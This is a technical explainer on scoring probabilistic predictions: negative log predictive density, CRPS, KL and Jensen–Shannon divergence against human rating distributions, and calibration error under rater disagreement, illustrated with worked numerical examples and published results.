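The proof depends on the logarithm. If we rewarded forecasters with the density itself, someone who believed in N(3.0, 0.5²) would expect a reward of 0.56 for reporting that distribution. Reporting a very narrow spike at 3.0 instead would raise the expected reward to 0.80. When there are more than two possible outcomes, the log score and its rescaled versions are the only proper scores that depend only on the density at the observed outcome.

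### The five forecasters in nats

In the running example, half of the true standard deviations are 0.5 and half are 1.5, so the average of log σ is −0.144. The ideal forecaster's ratio of squared error to stated variance averages 1, so its error penalty is 0.5 and its NLPD is 0.919 − 0.144 + 0.5 = 1.275.

| Forecaster | Average width penalty | Average error penalty | NLPD | Excess over ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
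| Ideal | −0.144 | 0.500 | 1.275 | 0 |
| Pooled | – | – | 1.462 | 0.187 |
| Too-wide | 0.549 | 0.125 | 1.593 | 0.318 |
| Too-narrow | −0.837 | 2.000 | 2.082 | 0.807 |
| Input-blind | – | – | 2.248 | 0.973 |

The pooled and input-blind forecasters predict mixtures. The Gaussian formula doesn't apply to mixtures, so the values for these forecasters come from numerical integration of the mixture density.

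The exponential of an excess in nats is the geometric mean ratio of the two forecasters' densities at the outcome. The ideal forecaster's density is e^0.187, or 1.21, times the pooled forecaster's and 2.65 times the input-blind forecaster's. The pooled and input-blind forecasters have zero calibration error, but they score worse here because they use less information about each input.

The too-narrow and too-wide forecasters are wrong by the same factor, yet their losses differ greatly. Let r be the stated standard deviation divided by the true one. The width penalty changes by log r, and the error penalty changes from 1/2 to 1/(2r²), so the excess loss is

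log r + 1/(2r²) − 1/2.

Predicting half the true spread raises the expected negative log predictive density by −0.693 + 2 − 0.5 = 0.807 nats, while predicting double raises it by 0.693 + 0.125 − 0.5 = 0.318. This asymmetry between overconfidence and underconfidence grows quickly with the size of the error. A spread that is 20% too small adds 0.06 nats and one that is 25% too large adds 0.04, but a spread ten times too small adds 47.2 nats and one ten times too large adds 1.8.

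Buchweitz and colleagues prove that the log score also favours overestimating the spread for several other families, including the Laplace and exponential distributions. But the preference reverses for the inverse gamma distribution and disappears for the Cauchy. The asymmetry can affect real rankings. In data from the Covid-19 Forecast Hub and a retail forecasting competition, forecasters who stated relatively wide distributions generally ranked at least as high under the log score as under the continuous ranked probability score, which favours narrow distributions.

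### Constants, sums and units

Two papers can report different NLPD values for identical predictions if one leaves out the constant ½ log 2π. The formula in Wang, Beck and colleagues omits it, which would turn the ideal forecaster's 1.275 into 0.356. Their results are consistent with this omission. On a standard sentence similarity test set, one model has an NLPD of 0.648 and a mean variance of 1.632. If the variance is about the same for every pair, the constant and the width penalty alone would come to 1.16 even with no errors, which is already higher than the reported NLPD.

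*Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation in Atomistic Machine Learning* (Dai, Adhikari and Wen, 2024) keeps the constant but sums over the data instead of averaging, so the ideal forecaster would score about 1,275 on 1,000 points. The Dawid–Sebastiani score, log σ² + (y − μ)²/σ², is twice the Gaussian loss without its constant, or 0.712 for the ideal forecaster. Some authors use base-2 logarithms, which give the loss in bits, and 1.275 nats are 1.84 bits. The metamodeling paper trains its network with a variant that adds a weighting factor β, set to 0.5, so its training loss is not an NLPD.

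Omitting the constant ½ log(2π) from the Gaussian negative log predictive density does not affect comparisons between models within a table if all the scores omit it, but it does affect comparisons between papers if only some include it. To check an unfamiliar implementation, one can score a prediction of N(0, 1) against an outcome of 0. The full formula gives 0.919, while the formula without the constant gives 0.

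The NLPD also depends on the units of the target. Multiplying all targets and predictions by *a* makes each density *a* times as wide and divides its height by *a*, which adds log *a* to the NLPD. Moving from a 0–5 scale to a 0–100 scale therefore adds log 20, or 3.0 nats, even though the predictions are no worse. Many pipelines standardize targets by dividing them by their standard deviation. In the running example, the standard deviation is 2.29, so this would lower every forecaster's NLPD by log 2.29, or 0.83.

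Nonlinear changes of scale also change the NLPD. If a model predicts the logarithm of a house price, converting its NLPD to the price scale adds the average log price, which is about 12.6 nats for houses costing around 300,000. Maat and Bloem (2026), in *Predicting integers from continuous parameters*, conclude that a log density has no units with a natural interpretation.

An NLPD on its own therefore can't show whether a model is good. *A Novel Regression Loss for Non-Parametric Uncertainty Optimization* (2021) illustrates this with two datasets, each scored against its own true Gaussian. Both Gaussians describe their data perfectly, but the NLPDs differ by log(σ₂/σ₁) because one dataset is noisier. Reporting the difference from a simple baseline in the same units, such as one Gaussian with the mean and standard deviation of the training targets, solves this. In the running example, that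 baseline scores 2.248, the same as the input-blind mixture to three decimals, and the ideal forecaster improves on it by 0.973 in any units.

### Outliers and near-zero spreads

The error penalty grows with the square of the distance between the outcome and the predicted mean, so a few predictions can determine the average. In a test set of 1,000, a single outcome 25 predicted standard deviations from its predicted mean adds 0.31 nats to the NLPD, about as much as doubling every predicted standard deviation.

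Wang, Beck and colleagues report extreme NLPDs for their model with a mean variance of about 0.005, a language model whose last layers had random weights. Its NLPD was 1,177 on biomedical sentence pairs, 6,594 on clinical pairs and infinite on general pairs, although its predicted means correlated well with the true scores. The clinical test set has 318 pairs, so the model's total loss there was about 2.1 million nats. A single pair with an error of 0.6 and a predicted standard deviation of 0.0003 could produce nearly all of that loss. Readers can't tell from the mean NLPD alone whether the model failed badly on one pair or on all of them.

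Rounding in software can also make the NLPD infinite. The density of a Gaussian rounds to zero at about 39 standard deviations from the mean in double precision, and at about 14 in single precision. Beyond that distance, code that computes the density and then takes its logarithm returns an infinite loss, whereas the Gaussian formula above gives a finite one. If the predicted standard deviation is zero, no formula gives a finite loss.

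Statisticians disagree about whether such severe penalties are desirable, and Buchweitz and colleagues describe both positions. Supporters argue that the threat of an infinite loss makes forecasters consider every possible event, however unlikely. Critics reply that forecasters then have to invent tiny, often arbitrary probabilities just to avoid an infinite loss.

A common fix is to set a floor on the density. *MCD* (2022), a paper on density estimation, uses a floor of 10⁻⁶, which caps each loss at 13.8 nats. The resulting score is no longer strictly proper, because a forecaster can report zero wherever the true density is below the floor, still be scored as if they had reported the floor, and move that probability to other outcomes.

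Mixing each prediction with a broad baseline distribution avoids this problem. The mixture is still a probability distribution, so the score stays proper for it. With 99% weight on the prediction and 1% on the baseline, mixing raises the loss by at most 0.01 nats on any prediction and limits the loss on an outlier to 4.6 nats more than the baseline's. The weights and the baseline must be fixed before testing, and the reported NLPD is then that of the mixture, not the original model.

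It helps to report the median loss and the share of the total loss that comes from the worst 1% of predictions. The median is not a proper score, but a large gap between it and the mean shows that a few predictions have very large losses. *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression* (2024) compared four metrics on several datasets and test-set sizes and found calibration error the most stable and interpretable, though it notes that NLPD also has uses.

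Even without outliers, the mean has sampling error. The ideal forecaster's loss on a single point has a standard deviation of about 0.90, so its NLPD has a standard error of 0.09 on 100 points and 0.03 on 1,000. A better way to compare two models is to compute the difference in loss for each input and take the standard error of those differences, which is usually smaller. For the ideal and too-wide forecasters, this standard error is 0.017 on 1,000 points.

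### Rounded and bounded targets

A density describes a target that can take any value in a range, but many targets, such as counts and ratings, repeat the same few values. A model can improve its score on these targets by placing a very narrow spike on each value.

On wine-quality data, where the grades are whole numbers from 3 to 8, a model can lower its loss without limit while ignoring the wine. Suppose it always gives each grade a probability of 1/6, in the form of a Gaussian spike with standard deviation s. Its loss is then log 6 + log s + 0.919 for every wine, which is −1.89 at s = 0.01 and −4.20 at s = 0.001. Each further tenfold narrowing lowers the loss by another 2.3 nats. The *MCD* paper suggests the whole-number grades as a possible reason its density estimator did much worse than two competitors on both wine datasets. *C2FAR* (2023), on time-series forecasting, warns against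 training flexible density models directly on likelihood for such data.

The solution is to score the probability of the interval that rounds to the observed value. If the targets have a step of h, the loss is

−log[F_i(y_i + h/2) − F_i(y_i − h/2)],

where F_i is the predicted cumulative distribution function. Maat and Bloem use this formula with h = 1 to turn a Gaussian into a distribution over integers. For N(3.0, 0.5²), an outcome of 3.5 and a scale with half-point steps, the interval runs from 3.25 to 3.75. Its probability is Φ(1.5) − Φ(0.5) = 0.24, so the loss is 1.42.

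This loss is never negative, and it reaches 0 only when the model assigns probability 1 to the observed outcome. The wine model's loss cannot fall below log 6 = 1.79, however thin its spikes. If a density is smooth and much wider than h, this loss is close to the negative log density minus log h, so models with such densities keep roughly their previous ranking.

The interval should match the rounding of the data, such as 0.2 for the average of five whole-number ratings. *Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression* (2026) instead divides the whole target range into ten equal bins, to compare models with continuous and discrete outputs on the same scale. These coarse bins discard any difference within a bin, so on a 0–5 scale, a model's score doesn't improve if it locates the outcome more precisely than half a point.

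Some models already predict probabilities for bins. TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables, divides the target axis into bins of unequal width, and Prior Labs' *predictive distribution* gives the density in each bin as its probability divided by its width. Without this division, the loss can't be compared with a Gaussian's. Very narrow bins also have the same weakness as density spikes on repeated target values.

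A Gaussian can also put probability outside a bounded scale. On a 0–5 scale, N(4.8, 0.5²) puts 34% of its probability above 5. Truncation removes that part and divides the remaining density by 0.66, which lowers the loss by 0.42 nats for every possible outcome. If many items score exactly 5, it is better to treat the top score as an interval with no upper end. With half-point steps, an outcome of 5 then gets all the probability above 4.75, which is 0.54, and its loss is 0.62 instead of the 1.03 it would be for the interval from 4.75 to 5.25. Either correction changes the predictive distribution, so a fair comparison applies the same one to every Gaussian model.

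### Scoring models that produce samples

Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles give several predictions for each input, not one density. If each of T passes gives a mean μ_t, and the observations have a noise variance of τ⁻¹ around it, the predictive density is the average

p(y) = (1/T) · Σ_t N(y; μ_t, τ⁻¹).

The loss is the negative logarithm of this average. A simpler option is to fit one Gaussian whose mean is the average of the μ_t and whose variance is the variance of the μ_t plus τ⁻¹.

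Suppose two passes give means of 2.5 and 3.5, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the outcome is 3.5. The averaged density gives a loss of 0.79 and the fitted Gaussian gives 0.82. It is a mistake to average the two passes' separate losses, which gives 1.23. That average measures how well a randomly chosen pass predicts on its own, and it can never be lower than the loss of the averaged density.

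Leaving out the noise is a more serious mistake. The spread of the μ_t measures only how much the passes disagree about the mean, and outcomes also vary around that mean. If the μ_t have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the correct total is √(0.04 + 0.25) = 0.54. When the outcomes vary by that much, the correct Gaussian has an expected loss of 0.80, while one with the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.2 has an expected loss of 2.93.

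Wang, Beck and colleagues include the noise term when they introduce Monte Carlo dropout, but in their evaluation they take the mean and standard deviation from 30 dropout passes. Part of the overconfidence in their dropout results may therefore come from the missing noise rather than dropout itself. One can estimate the noise variance τ⁻¹ by minimizing NLPD on validation data, or train the network to predict a noise variance for each input.

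When the samples are draws of the outcome itself, including noise, the number of samples affects the loss. Even if they come from exactly the right Gaussian, a Gaussian fitted to 30 of them has an expected loss 0.04 nats above the ideal. The excess is 0.15 nats with ten samples and 0.56 with five, so a model that produces only five samples can look much worse than it is.

### Better predictions or better uncertainty

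NLPD falls when a model's errors get smaller, as well as when the model predicts their size more accurately. If the errors are Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the model predicts σ correctly, its NLPD is 1.419 + log σ, so halving σ lowers it by 0.69 nats. In *Quantification vs. Reduction*, a workshop poster marked as work in progress, Kelen, Jung and Benczúr (2025) argue that published gains in NLPD may therefore come from reducing uncertainty instead of describing it better.

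For example, model A's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, and it predicts 0.5. Model B's errors have a standard deviation of 0.3, but it predicts 0.2, so its 80% intervals contain only 61% of outcomes. A's NLPD is 0.73 and B's is 0.43. A paper that presented B as a new method for estimating uncertainty could report a clear improvement in NLPD, even though B is less well calibrated than A.

Kelen and colleagues analyse the case of a target with no noise, where all uncertainty is the model's own error. The distribution of the errors then changes whenever the model's mean predictions improve. They infer that the theory of proper scoring rules doesn't apply, since it assumes a fixed target distribution. This seems too strong, because the distribution of the outcome given the input is fixed, and without noise it is a single point. A model with smaller errors can come closer to that point,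 so it is reasonable for that model to get a better NLPD as an overall predictor. The argument is more convincing as an objection to using NLPD to compare methods of estimating uncertainty when their mean predictions also differ.

They also find that a model's uncertainty about the variance has almost no effect on the score, because this uncertainty changes the shape of the predictive distribution but not its overall variance. For example, the pooled forecaster's mixture, which allows for two possible noise levels, scores 1.462, while a single Gaussian with the same variance scores 1.531, only 0.07 worse.

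Uncertainty methods are easiest to compare cleanly when they all use the same mean predictions. If that is impossible, each model can be compared with a baseline that keeps its means but uses one constant standard deviation fitted on validation data. Model A would score 0.73 with either its predicted standard deviations or the constant. Model B would score 0.21 with the constant, so its predicted standard deviations make its score 0.22 nats worse.

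*Uncertainty Quantification Using Neural Networks for Molecular Property Prediction* (2020) subtracts from a model's NLPD the lowest value possible given the model's actual errors. Reaching that minimum requires each predicted standard deviation to equal the size of the corresponding error, which no forecaster can know in advance. With Gaussian noise, even the ideal forecaster would score 0.635 nats above the minimum, so a gap of that size is not evidence of poor uncertainty estimates.

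### The continuous ranked probability score

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is also strictly proper, for distributions with a finite mean, but it takes distance into account. If X and X′ are independent draws from the predictive distribution, the loss is

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|.

For a Gaussian, with z = (y − μ)/σ and φ the standard Gaussian density, this becomes

σ · [z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π].

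The score has the same units as the target and equals the absolute error when the prediction is a single value. It doesn't need a density, so one can estimate it directly from samples, and thin spikes on repeated target values can't push it below 0.

| Forecaster | NLPD | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1.275 | 0.564 |
| Pooled | 1.462 | 0.597 |
| Too-wide | 1.593 | 0.656 |
| Too-narrow | 2.082 | 0.610 |
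| Input-blind | 2.248 | 1.290 |

Negative log predictive density and CRPS rank the too-narrow and too-wide forecasters in opposite order. Doubling every spread raises CRPS by 0.092, and halving it raises CRPS by 0.046, exactly half as much. Both scores are proper, so both rank the ideal forecaster first, but propriety doesn't determine how they rank imperfect forecasters.

CRPS penalizes outliers much less than log loss does. If the prediction is N(3.0, 0.5²) and the outcome is 8, the log loss is 50.2 nats, while CRPS is 4.7, slightly less than the absolute error of 5. *Nonparametric Distribution Regression Re-calibration* (Jung, 2026) describes a target with almost no noise, where a small error in the mean can make the log loss very large but leaves CRPS close to 0. For example, with a stated standard deviation of 0.001 and an error of 0.01, the log loss is 44 nats and CRPS is 0.009. Whether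 a severe penalty is appropriate depends on whether the user relies on the stated precision or only needs a value close to the truth.

Average CRPS gives more weight to inputs with large spreads. In the running example, the hard inputs account for three quarters of the ideal forecaster's CRPS. Doubling the stated spread raises CRPS by 0.137 on a hard input and 0.046 on an easy one, whereas it raises the log loss by 0.318 on both. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) reports that average CRPS also tends to increase strongly with the magnitude of the target. An average over small towns and large cities would therefore depend mostly on the forecasts for the cities.

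Some recent benchmarks report several proper scores together. Landsgesell and Knoll (2026) built ScoringBench for models such as TabPFN, which output full distributions. Most regression benchmarks score only these models' point predictions, and averages of point errors often hide poor performance in the tails. ScoringBench therefore includes CRPS, a version of CRPS that gives chosen regions more weight, and an interval score.

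## Computing KL divergence against a distribution of human ratings

When several people rate the same item, KL divergence measures the extra log loss from using a model's distribution instead of the distribution of their ratings. It is closely related to NLPD, but its value also depends on which distribution comes first, how zero probabilities are handled and how many people rated the item.

### Formulas for categories and for Gaussians

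If a share q_k of the raters choose category k and the model gives that category the probability p_k, then

KL(q‖p) = Σ_k q_k · log(q_k / p_k).

The most widely used data for such comparisons is ChaosNLI, which Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) introduced in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*. In its main part, 100 people judged whether a statement follows from a short text (entailment), contradicts it, or neither (neutral). Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, gives 62% entailment, 25% neutral and 13% contradiction as a typical split. If a model predicts 90%, 8% and 2%, the divergence is

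0.62 · log(0.62/0.90) + 0.25 · log(0.25/0.08) + 0.13 · log(0.13/0.02) = 0.297 nats.

A model that gave each label a probability of one third would score 0.190. The first model picks the majority label but scores worse, because it gives too little probability to the labels that 38% of the raters chose.

For a reference N(μ₀, σ₀²) and a model N(μ₁, σ₁²), the divergence is

log(σ₁/σ₀) + [σ₀² + (μ₀ − μ₁)²] / (2σ₁²) − ½.

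The 15 ratings of the canoe sentences have a mean of 1.7 and a standard deviation of 1.0. The KL divergence from the ratings, modelled as N(1.7, 1.0²), to a prediction of N(2.2, 0.5²) is −0.693 + 1.25/0.5 − 0.5 = 1.307 nats. Of this, 0.807 comes from the predicted standard deviation being half that of the ratings, and 0.5 comes from the error in the mean.

Unlike NLPD, KL divergence doesn't depend on the units of the target.

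### NLPD and KL on the same reference

Expected log loss is the sum of the reference's entropy and the KL divergence:

E[−log p(Y)] = H(q) + KL(q‖p), where Y follows q.

The entropy H(q) is the expected log loss of a model that predicts the reference distribution exactly. For the split of 62%, 25% and 13%, it is 0.908 nats. The overconfident model's average log loss over the 100 ratings is 1.205 nats, the sum of this entropy and the KL divergence of 0.297. Since the entropy is the same for every model scored against the same reference, NLPD and KL divergence give the same ranking and the same difference between any two models.

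We can therefore rank models by KL divergence by averaging their log loss over individual ratings, without building a reference distribution. In *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) use log loss on human labels this way to assess how close a language model's ratings are to the human distribution. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) recalibrated classifiers by minimizing log loss on one randomly drawn rater's label per example, and matched the results from full label distributions.

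The identity is also a useful check on published tables. In *Seeing the Big through the Small*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) report both log loss and KL divergence for models fine-tuned on different kinds of labels. On their development set, the log loss is always about 0.749 plus three times the reported KL divergence. They probably averaged the KL terms over the three labels, as the PyTorch library does by default, instead of summing them. They compare one of these values, 0.665, with a correctly summed 0.364 from another table. If it were also summed, the 0.665 would be about 2.0.

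### Why a paper's NLPD and KL may disagree

If NLPD and KL divergence rank two models differently in a paper, the paper probably computed them against different references. Suppose two models predict a mean of 1.9 for the canoe sentences, one with a standard deviation of 0.3 and the other with 1.0. The table below gives their scores against the mean rating and against the spread of the ratings.

| Prediction | NLPD, outcome 1.7 | KL from N(1.7, 1.0²) |
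|---|---|---|
| N(1.9, 0.3²) | −0.06 | 4.07 |
| N(1.9, 1.0²) | 0.94 | 0.02 |

The narrow prediction fits the average opinion better but individual opinions much worse. Two of the models that Wang and colleagues tested on USTS, their Chinese similarity corpus, similarly rank in opposite orders under NLPD and KL. Reversing the KL divergence or treating zeros differently can also make the two metrics give different rankings.

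### The direction of the divergence

KL(reference‖model) is the extra log loss expected from predicting ratings with the model's distribution instead of the reference distribution. It averages over the reference, so it is large when the model gives low density to values that raters often choose. KL(model‖reference) averages over the model's distribution and does not measure this extra loss. It is large when the model puts probability where ratings are rare.

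In the running example, the reference for each input is the ideal forecaster's distribution, so KL(reference‖model) equals each forecaster's excess NLPD over the ideal.

| Forecaster | KL(reference‖model) | KL(model‖reference) |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0 | 0 |
| Pooled | 0.187 | 0.702 |
| Too-wide | 0.318 | 0.807 |
| Too-narrow | 0.807 | 0.318 |
| Input-blind | 0.973 | 8.80 |

Reversing the divergence swaps the values for the narrow and wide Gaussians. The too-narrow forecaster goes from second-worst to best of the four imperfect ones, because its predictions always stay close to the true mean. If a paper reports "KL divergence" without stating the order, its metric could therefore favor overconfident forecasters.

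Nie and colleagues, Kohli, and Chen and colleagues all put the human distribution first in the KL divergence. Reversing the order is impractical with rating histograms because the divergence is then infinite whenever the model gives any probability to a label that no rater chose.

### Zero probabilities and smoothing

When the human distribution is the first argument, a label that no rater chose adds nothing to the sum. But the divergence is infinite if the model gives zero probability to a label that even one rater chose. This often happens when the model's distribution is estimated from counts, such as the counts from ten repeated answers by a language model.

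Chen and colleagues compared several sources of labels with the 100 ChaosNLI ratings for each of 341 items. The original dataset's single label per item had a KL divergence of 9.288. The true value is infinite, because a single label assigns zero probability to the other labels, and some raters chose those labels on many of these items. The software must have replaced the zeros with a small number.

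The published figures are consistent with a replacement value of 10⁻¹⁰. On average, 43.5% of the ratings differ from the single label, and each of these contributes log 10¹⁰, or 23.0 nats. The average cross-entropy is therefore 10.0 nats, and subtracting the ratings' average entropy of 0.73 gives a KL divergence of 9.28. With a replacement value of 10⁻⁶, the KL divergence for the same labels would have been about 5.3.

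Maia Polo and colleagues report smoothing their language models' probabilities by adding a small constant, such as 0.01, and rescaling them to sum to one. For the split of 62%, 25% and 13%, a model that gives entailment a probability of 1 would score 0.87 after smoothing with 0.01, but 7.84 with a floor of 10⁻¹⁰. As with NLPD, the score then describes the smoothed model, and every model must be smoothed the same way.

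### Jensen–Shannon measures

Some authors avoid infinite values by comparing both distributions with their average, m = (p + q)/2. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m).

Jensen-Shannon divergence is always finite, because m, the average of p and q, is positive wherever p or q is. It is also symmetric, so the too-narrow and too-wide forecasters get the same score. With base-2 logarithms, it lies between 0 and 1.

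Nie and colleagues chose the Jensen–Shannon distance, the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, as their main measure because it is symmetric, bounded and a true metric. Papers abbreviate both the divergence and the distance as "JSD". For the overconfident model above, the divergence is 0.058 nats or 0.084 bits, and the distance is 0.242 with natural logarithms or 0.290 with base-2 logarithms. Comparing reported JSD values therefore requires knowing the logarithm base and whether each value is a divergence or a distance.

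A bounded measure can rank predictions differently from KL divergence. Chen and colleagues used four experts' labels as a prediction of the 100 ratings. The experts' KL divergence was 3.604, about ten times the uniform distribution's 0.364, but their Jensen–Shannon distance was slightly better, at 0.282 against 0.307. Four experts' counts contain information about which label is popular, but a count of zero among four people is not a credible estimate of a label's probability.

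Nie and colleagues found a similar contrast on a part of ChaosNLI where raters choose the more plausible of two explanations. The language model ALBERT agreed with the majority more often than any other model tested. Its Jensen–Shannon distance was 0.221, compared with 0.321 for a uniform guess. But its KL divergence was 2.96, compared with 0.406 for the uniform guess, because ALBERT was far too confident when it disagreed with the majority.

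Bounded measures can favor exaggerated predictions when there are few raters. Suppose 70% of people would choose label A over B, but only one person rates each item. Total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, has an expected value of 0.42 for a model that states 70% and 0.30 for one that is certain of A. These are the values of the improper absolute-difference score in the rain example. The Jensen–Shannon divergence also favors exaggeration, though less, with an expected value of 0.185 nats for stating 70% and 0.179 for stating 80%. KL(reference‖model) reduces to log loss here, so stating 70% gives the lowest expected value.

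### How many raters a reference needs

With n raters and K categories, even a model that predicts the wider population's distribution exactly has an expected KL divergence of about (K − 1)/(2n). For three categories, this is 0.01 with 100 raters and 0.1 with ten. The approximation is poor when there are very few raters.

Having few raters inflates KL values equally for every model, because the inflation comes only from the entropy of the sampled ratings. It also makes comparisons between models noisier, but doesn't favour any model on average.

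A second panel of raters provides a practical benchmark for a model's KL divergence. Nie and colleagues collected 100 more ratings from new raters for each of 200 items in each part of ChaosNLI. The KL divergence between the two panels was about 0.04, while the lowest divergence for any model on any part was 0.47. Sampling noise alone would produce only 0.01 to 0.02, so the panels may have differed slightly, or rare labels missing from one panel may have raised the average.

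With only one panel of raters, we can estimate sampling noise by splitting the panel in half. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, divided the ChaosNLI raters into two groups of 50 and found an average Manhattan distance (the sum of absolute differences) of 0.158 between their rating distributions. The predictions of a language model used as a judge had about three times that error. Both halves contain sampling noise, so a perfect model compared with one half would have a smaller distance, about 0.158/√2 = 0.11.

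Gaussian references need more care, because a small panel can agree by chance and produce a standard deviation near zero. Wang and colleagues studied this on 200 USTS sentence pairs. They fitted one Gaussian to the first four raters' ratings and another to ratings from a growing group of new raters, and computed KL(first group‖second group).

| Raters in the second group | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
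| 100 contentious pairs | 12.83 | 5.08 | 5.45 | 3.51 | 2.82 |
| 100 uncontroversial pairs | 4.26 | 2.58 | 0.98 | 1.03 | 0.93 |

They concluded that four raters are enough for uncontroversial pairs but not for contentious ones, and collected 15 more ratings for each of the 6,051 contentious pairs in the corpus.

Most of this decline would happen even if both groups were random samples from the same Gaussian population. The expected divergence would then fall from about 2.0 with four new raters to about 0.4 with fifteen, which is nearly the same proportional fall as in both rows of the table.

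The difference in level is more informative. Contentious pairs score over six times these values, and uncontroversial pairs about twice. One reason is that the first four raters tended to give higher scores than later raters. Another is that Wang and colleagues classified pairs as contentious when those four raters disagreed, which selects pairs whose first four ratings were widely spread partly by chance.

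### Ratings in two camps

A Gaussian reference also hides disagreement between distinct groups. Suppose half the ratings cluster around 1 and half around 4, each with a standard deviation of 0.3. The Gaussian with the same overall mean and standard deviation is N(2.5, 1.53²). A model that predicts this Gaussian has a KL divergence of 0 from the reference, although its density peaks where nobody gave a rating. Its divergence from the actual two-group distribution is 0.94 nats.

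Wang and colleagues tested how common this is by fitting mixtures of Gaussians to contentious pairs. On 2,000 held-out pairs, the mixture had a higher likelihood than a single Gaussian for 83%, but only 11.3% had a second component with a weight of at least 0.2. They therefore kept a single Gaussian for every pair, which is reasonable for most pairs but makes the reference distribution wrong for about one contentious pair in nine. Scoring each raw rating by its log loss avoids the problem, as does binning the scale and using the categorical formula.

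### Matching the spread of opinion and finding the disputed items

A model can have a low average divergence without predicting which items people disagree about. Researchers test this separately with the entropy correlation, which measures how closely the entropy of the model's distribution tracks the entropy of the raters' distribution across items.

Kohli found that the two goals need different numbers of raters. Kohli trained a language model on ChaosNLI label distributions built from 3 to 100 raters per item, and evaluated every version against all 100 ratings for each of 467 test items. The percentages below show how much each panel size achieved of the improvement gained by moving from majority labels to 100 raters.

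| Raters per training item | KL divergence | Share of gain | Entropy correlation | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label only | 0.232 | 0% | 0.482 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.154 | 81% | 0.569 | 51% |
| 10 | 0.144 | 91% | 0.608 | 74% |
| 20 | 0.140 | 94% | 0.633 | 89% |
| 100 | 0.135 | 100% | 0.652 | 100% |

Kohli's explanation is that KL divergence depends mostly on the share of the most popular label, which a few raters can estimate well. Entropy also depends on the less popular labels. The same pattern appeared in a dataset of safety ratings, where three raters achieved 90% of the gain in KL divergence but only 62% of the gain in entropy correlation.

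These numbers apply to training labels, and don't show that ten raters are enough for a *test* reference. The study also compared the entropy of a subsample's labels with the entropy of all 100 labels, which is closer to that question. The correlation was only 0.44 for three raters, 0.74 for ten and 0.85 for twenty.

Label smoothing, which mixes every training label with the same uniform distribution, can lower KL divergence with little change in the entropy correlation. In Kohli's main comparison, smoothing lowered KL divergence from 0.226 to 0.175 at best, while training on the raters' distributions lowered it to 0.136. The entropy correlation stayed between 0.45 and 0.49 at every strength of smoothing, but training on the raters' distributions raised it to 0.64.

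Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report a similar gap in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*. They compared model predictions with human judgements of 2,000 Reddit comments, each labelled by three to five raters using 28 categories. Four language models without task-specific training answered 40 times per comment, and the shares of answers in each category formed the predicted distributions. A smaller model, RoBERTa, had been fine-tuned on the task.

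| Model | Jensen–Shannon divergence (bits) | Entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.299 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.453 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.558 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.584 | 0.22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.587 | 0.20 |

Qwen3-8B had the lowest divergence of the four general models but was hardly better at finding the disputed comments. Inoshita and colleagues attribute its low divergence to cautious predictions, including too many "neutral" answers, that avoided large errors.

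Part of every divergence in this table is noise from the small rating panels. If opinion on a comment is evenly split between two emotions and three people each choose one, even a perfect model has an expected score of 0.09 bits. The gaps between models are more reliable than any model's distance from 0.

Recalibration can bring predictions closer to the distribution of human ratings without retraining. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) evaluated models of cyberbullying severity against the annotators' label distributions. A model trained on majority labels had a log score of 1.244, and label smoothing lowered this to 1.116. Recalibration with a map fitted to majority labels gave 0.798, and a 12-parameter map fitted to label distributions gave 0.764. The two recalibrated results also differ by 0.034 in KL divergence, by the identity above. Their total variation distances were almost equal,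 at 0.237 and 0.233.

### Calibration error against majority labels

ECE for classification needs one correct label for each item, and researchers usually use the majority vote. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) argue against this in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*. Suppose an oracle predicts the exact distribution of the raters' labels. Its top label always matches the majority vote, so its accuracy is 100%, but its confidence is the majority's share, which might be 62%. ECE counts the difference as underconfidence, although the oracle's probabilities are right.

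Baan and colleagues confirmed this on the part of ChaosNLI drawn from the SNLI dataset. They also tested temperature scaling, which divides a classifier's raw scores by one constant to make it more or less confident.

| Model | ECE against majority labels | Mean total variation distance from raters |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| RoBERTa after temperature scaling | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| Oracle | 0.25 | 0 |

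Temperature scaling removed most of the ECE but barely brought the predictions closer to the raters' distributions. The oracle had the worst ECE of the three. Kohli's results show the same conflict between ECE and KL divergence in trained models. Training on majority labels gave an ECE of 0.036 and a KL divergence of 0.226, while training on the raters' distributions gave 0.098 and 0.136.

Baan and colleagues recommend comparing distributions item by item, with total variation distance as the strictest of their three measures. They call it a proper scoring rule, but this is true only if the reference is the actual distribution of opinion. With few raters per item, it gives better scores to exaggerated predictions, as the one-rater example shows. This is a minor problem in ChaosNLI, which has 100 raters per item, but most datasets have far fewer.

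Tao and colleagues reply that ECE is still useful if we draw the correct label at random from the raters' labels instead of deciding it by vote. They repeat the draw 100 times and average the results. This "true-label" ECE measures how overconfident a model seems to a user who sees one person's judgement at a time, and the oracle scores close to 0 on it.

Their simulated example has three groups of points, one of which has labels split 70% to 30%. Temperature scaling fitted to majority labels reduced the ordinary ECE from 3.25% to 1.11% but raised the true-label ECE from 6.26% to 9.64%. The scaling had made the model more confident on the ambiguous group, where the ordinary ECE always counts the majority label as correct.

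Recalibrating with full label distributions gave a true-label ECE 55% to 87% lower than temperature scaling on majority labels across four image and text benchmarks, two of which had simulated annotations.

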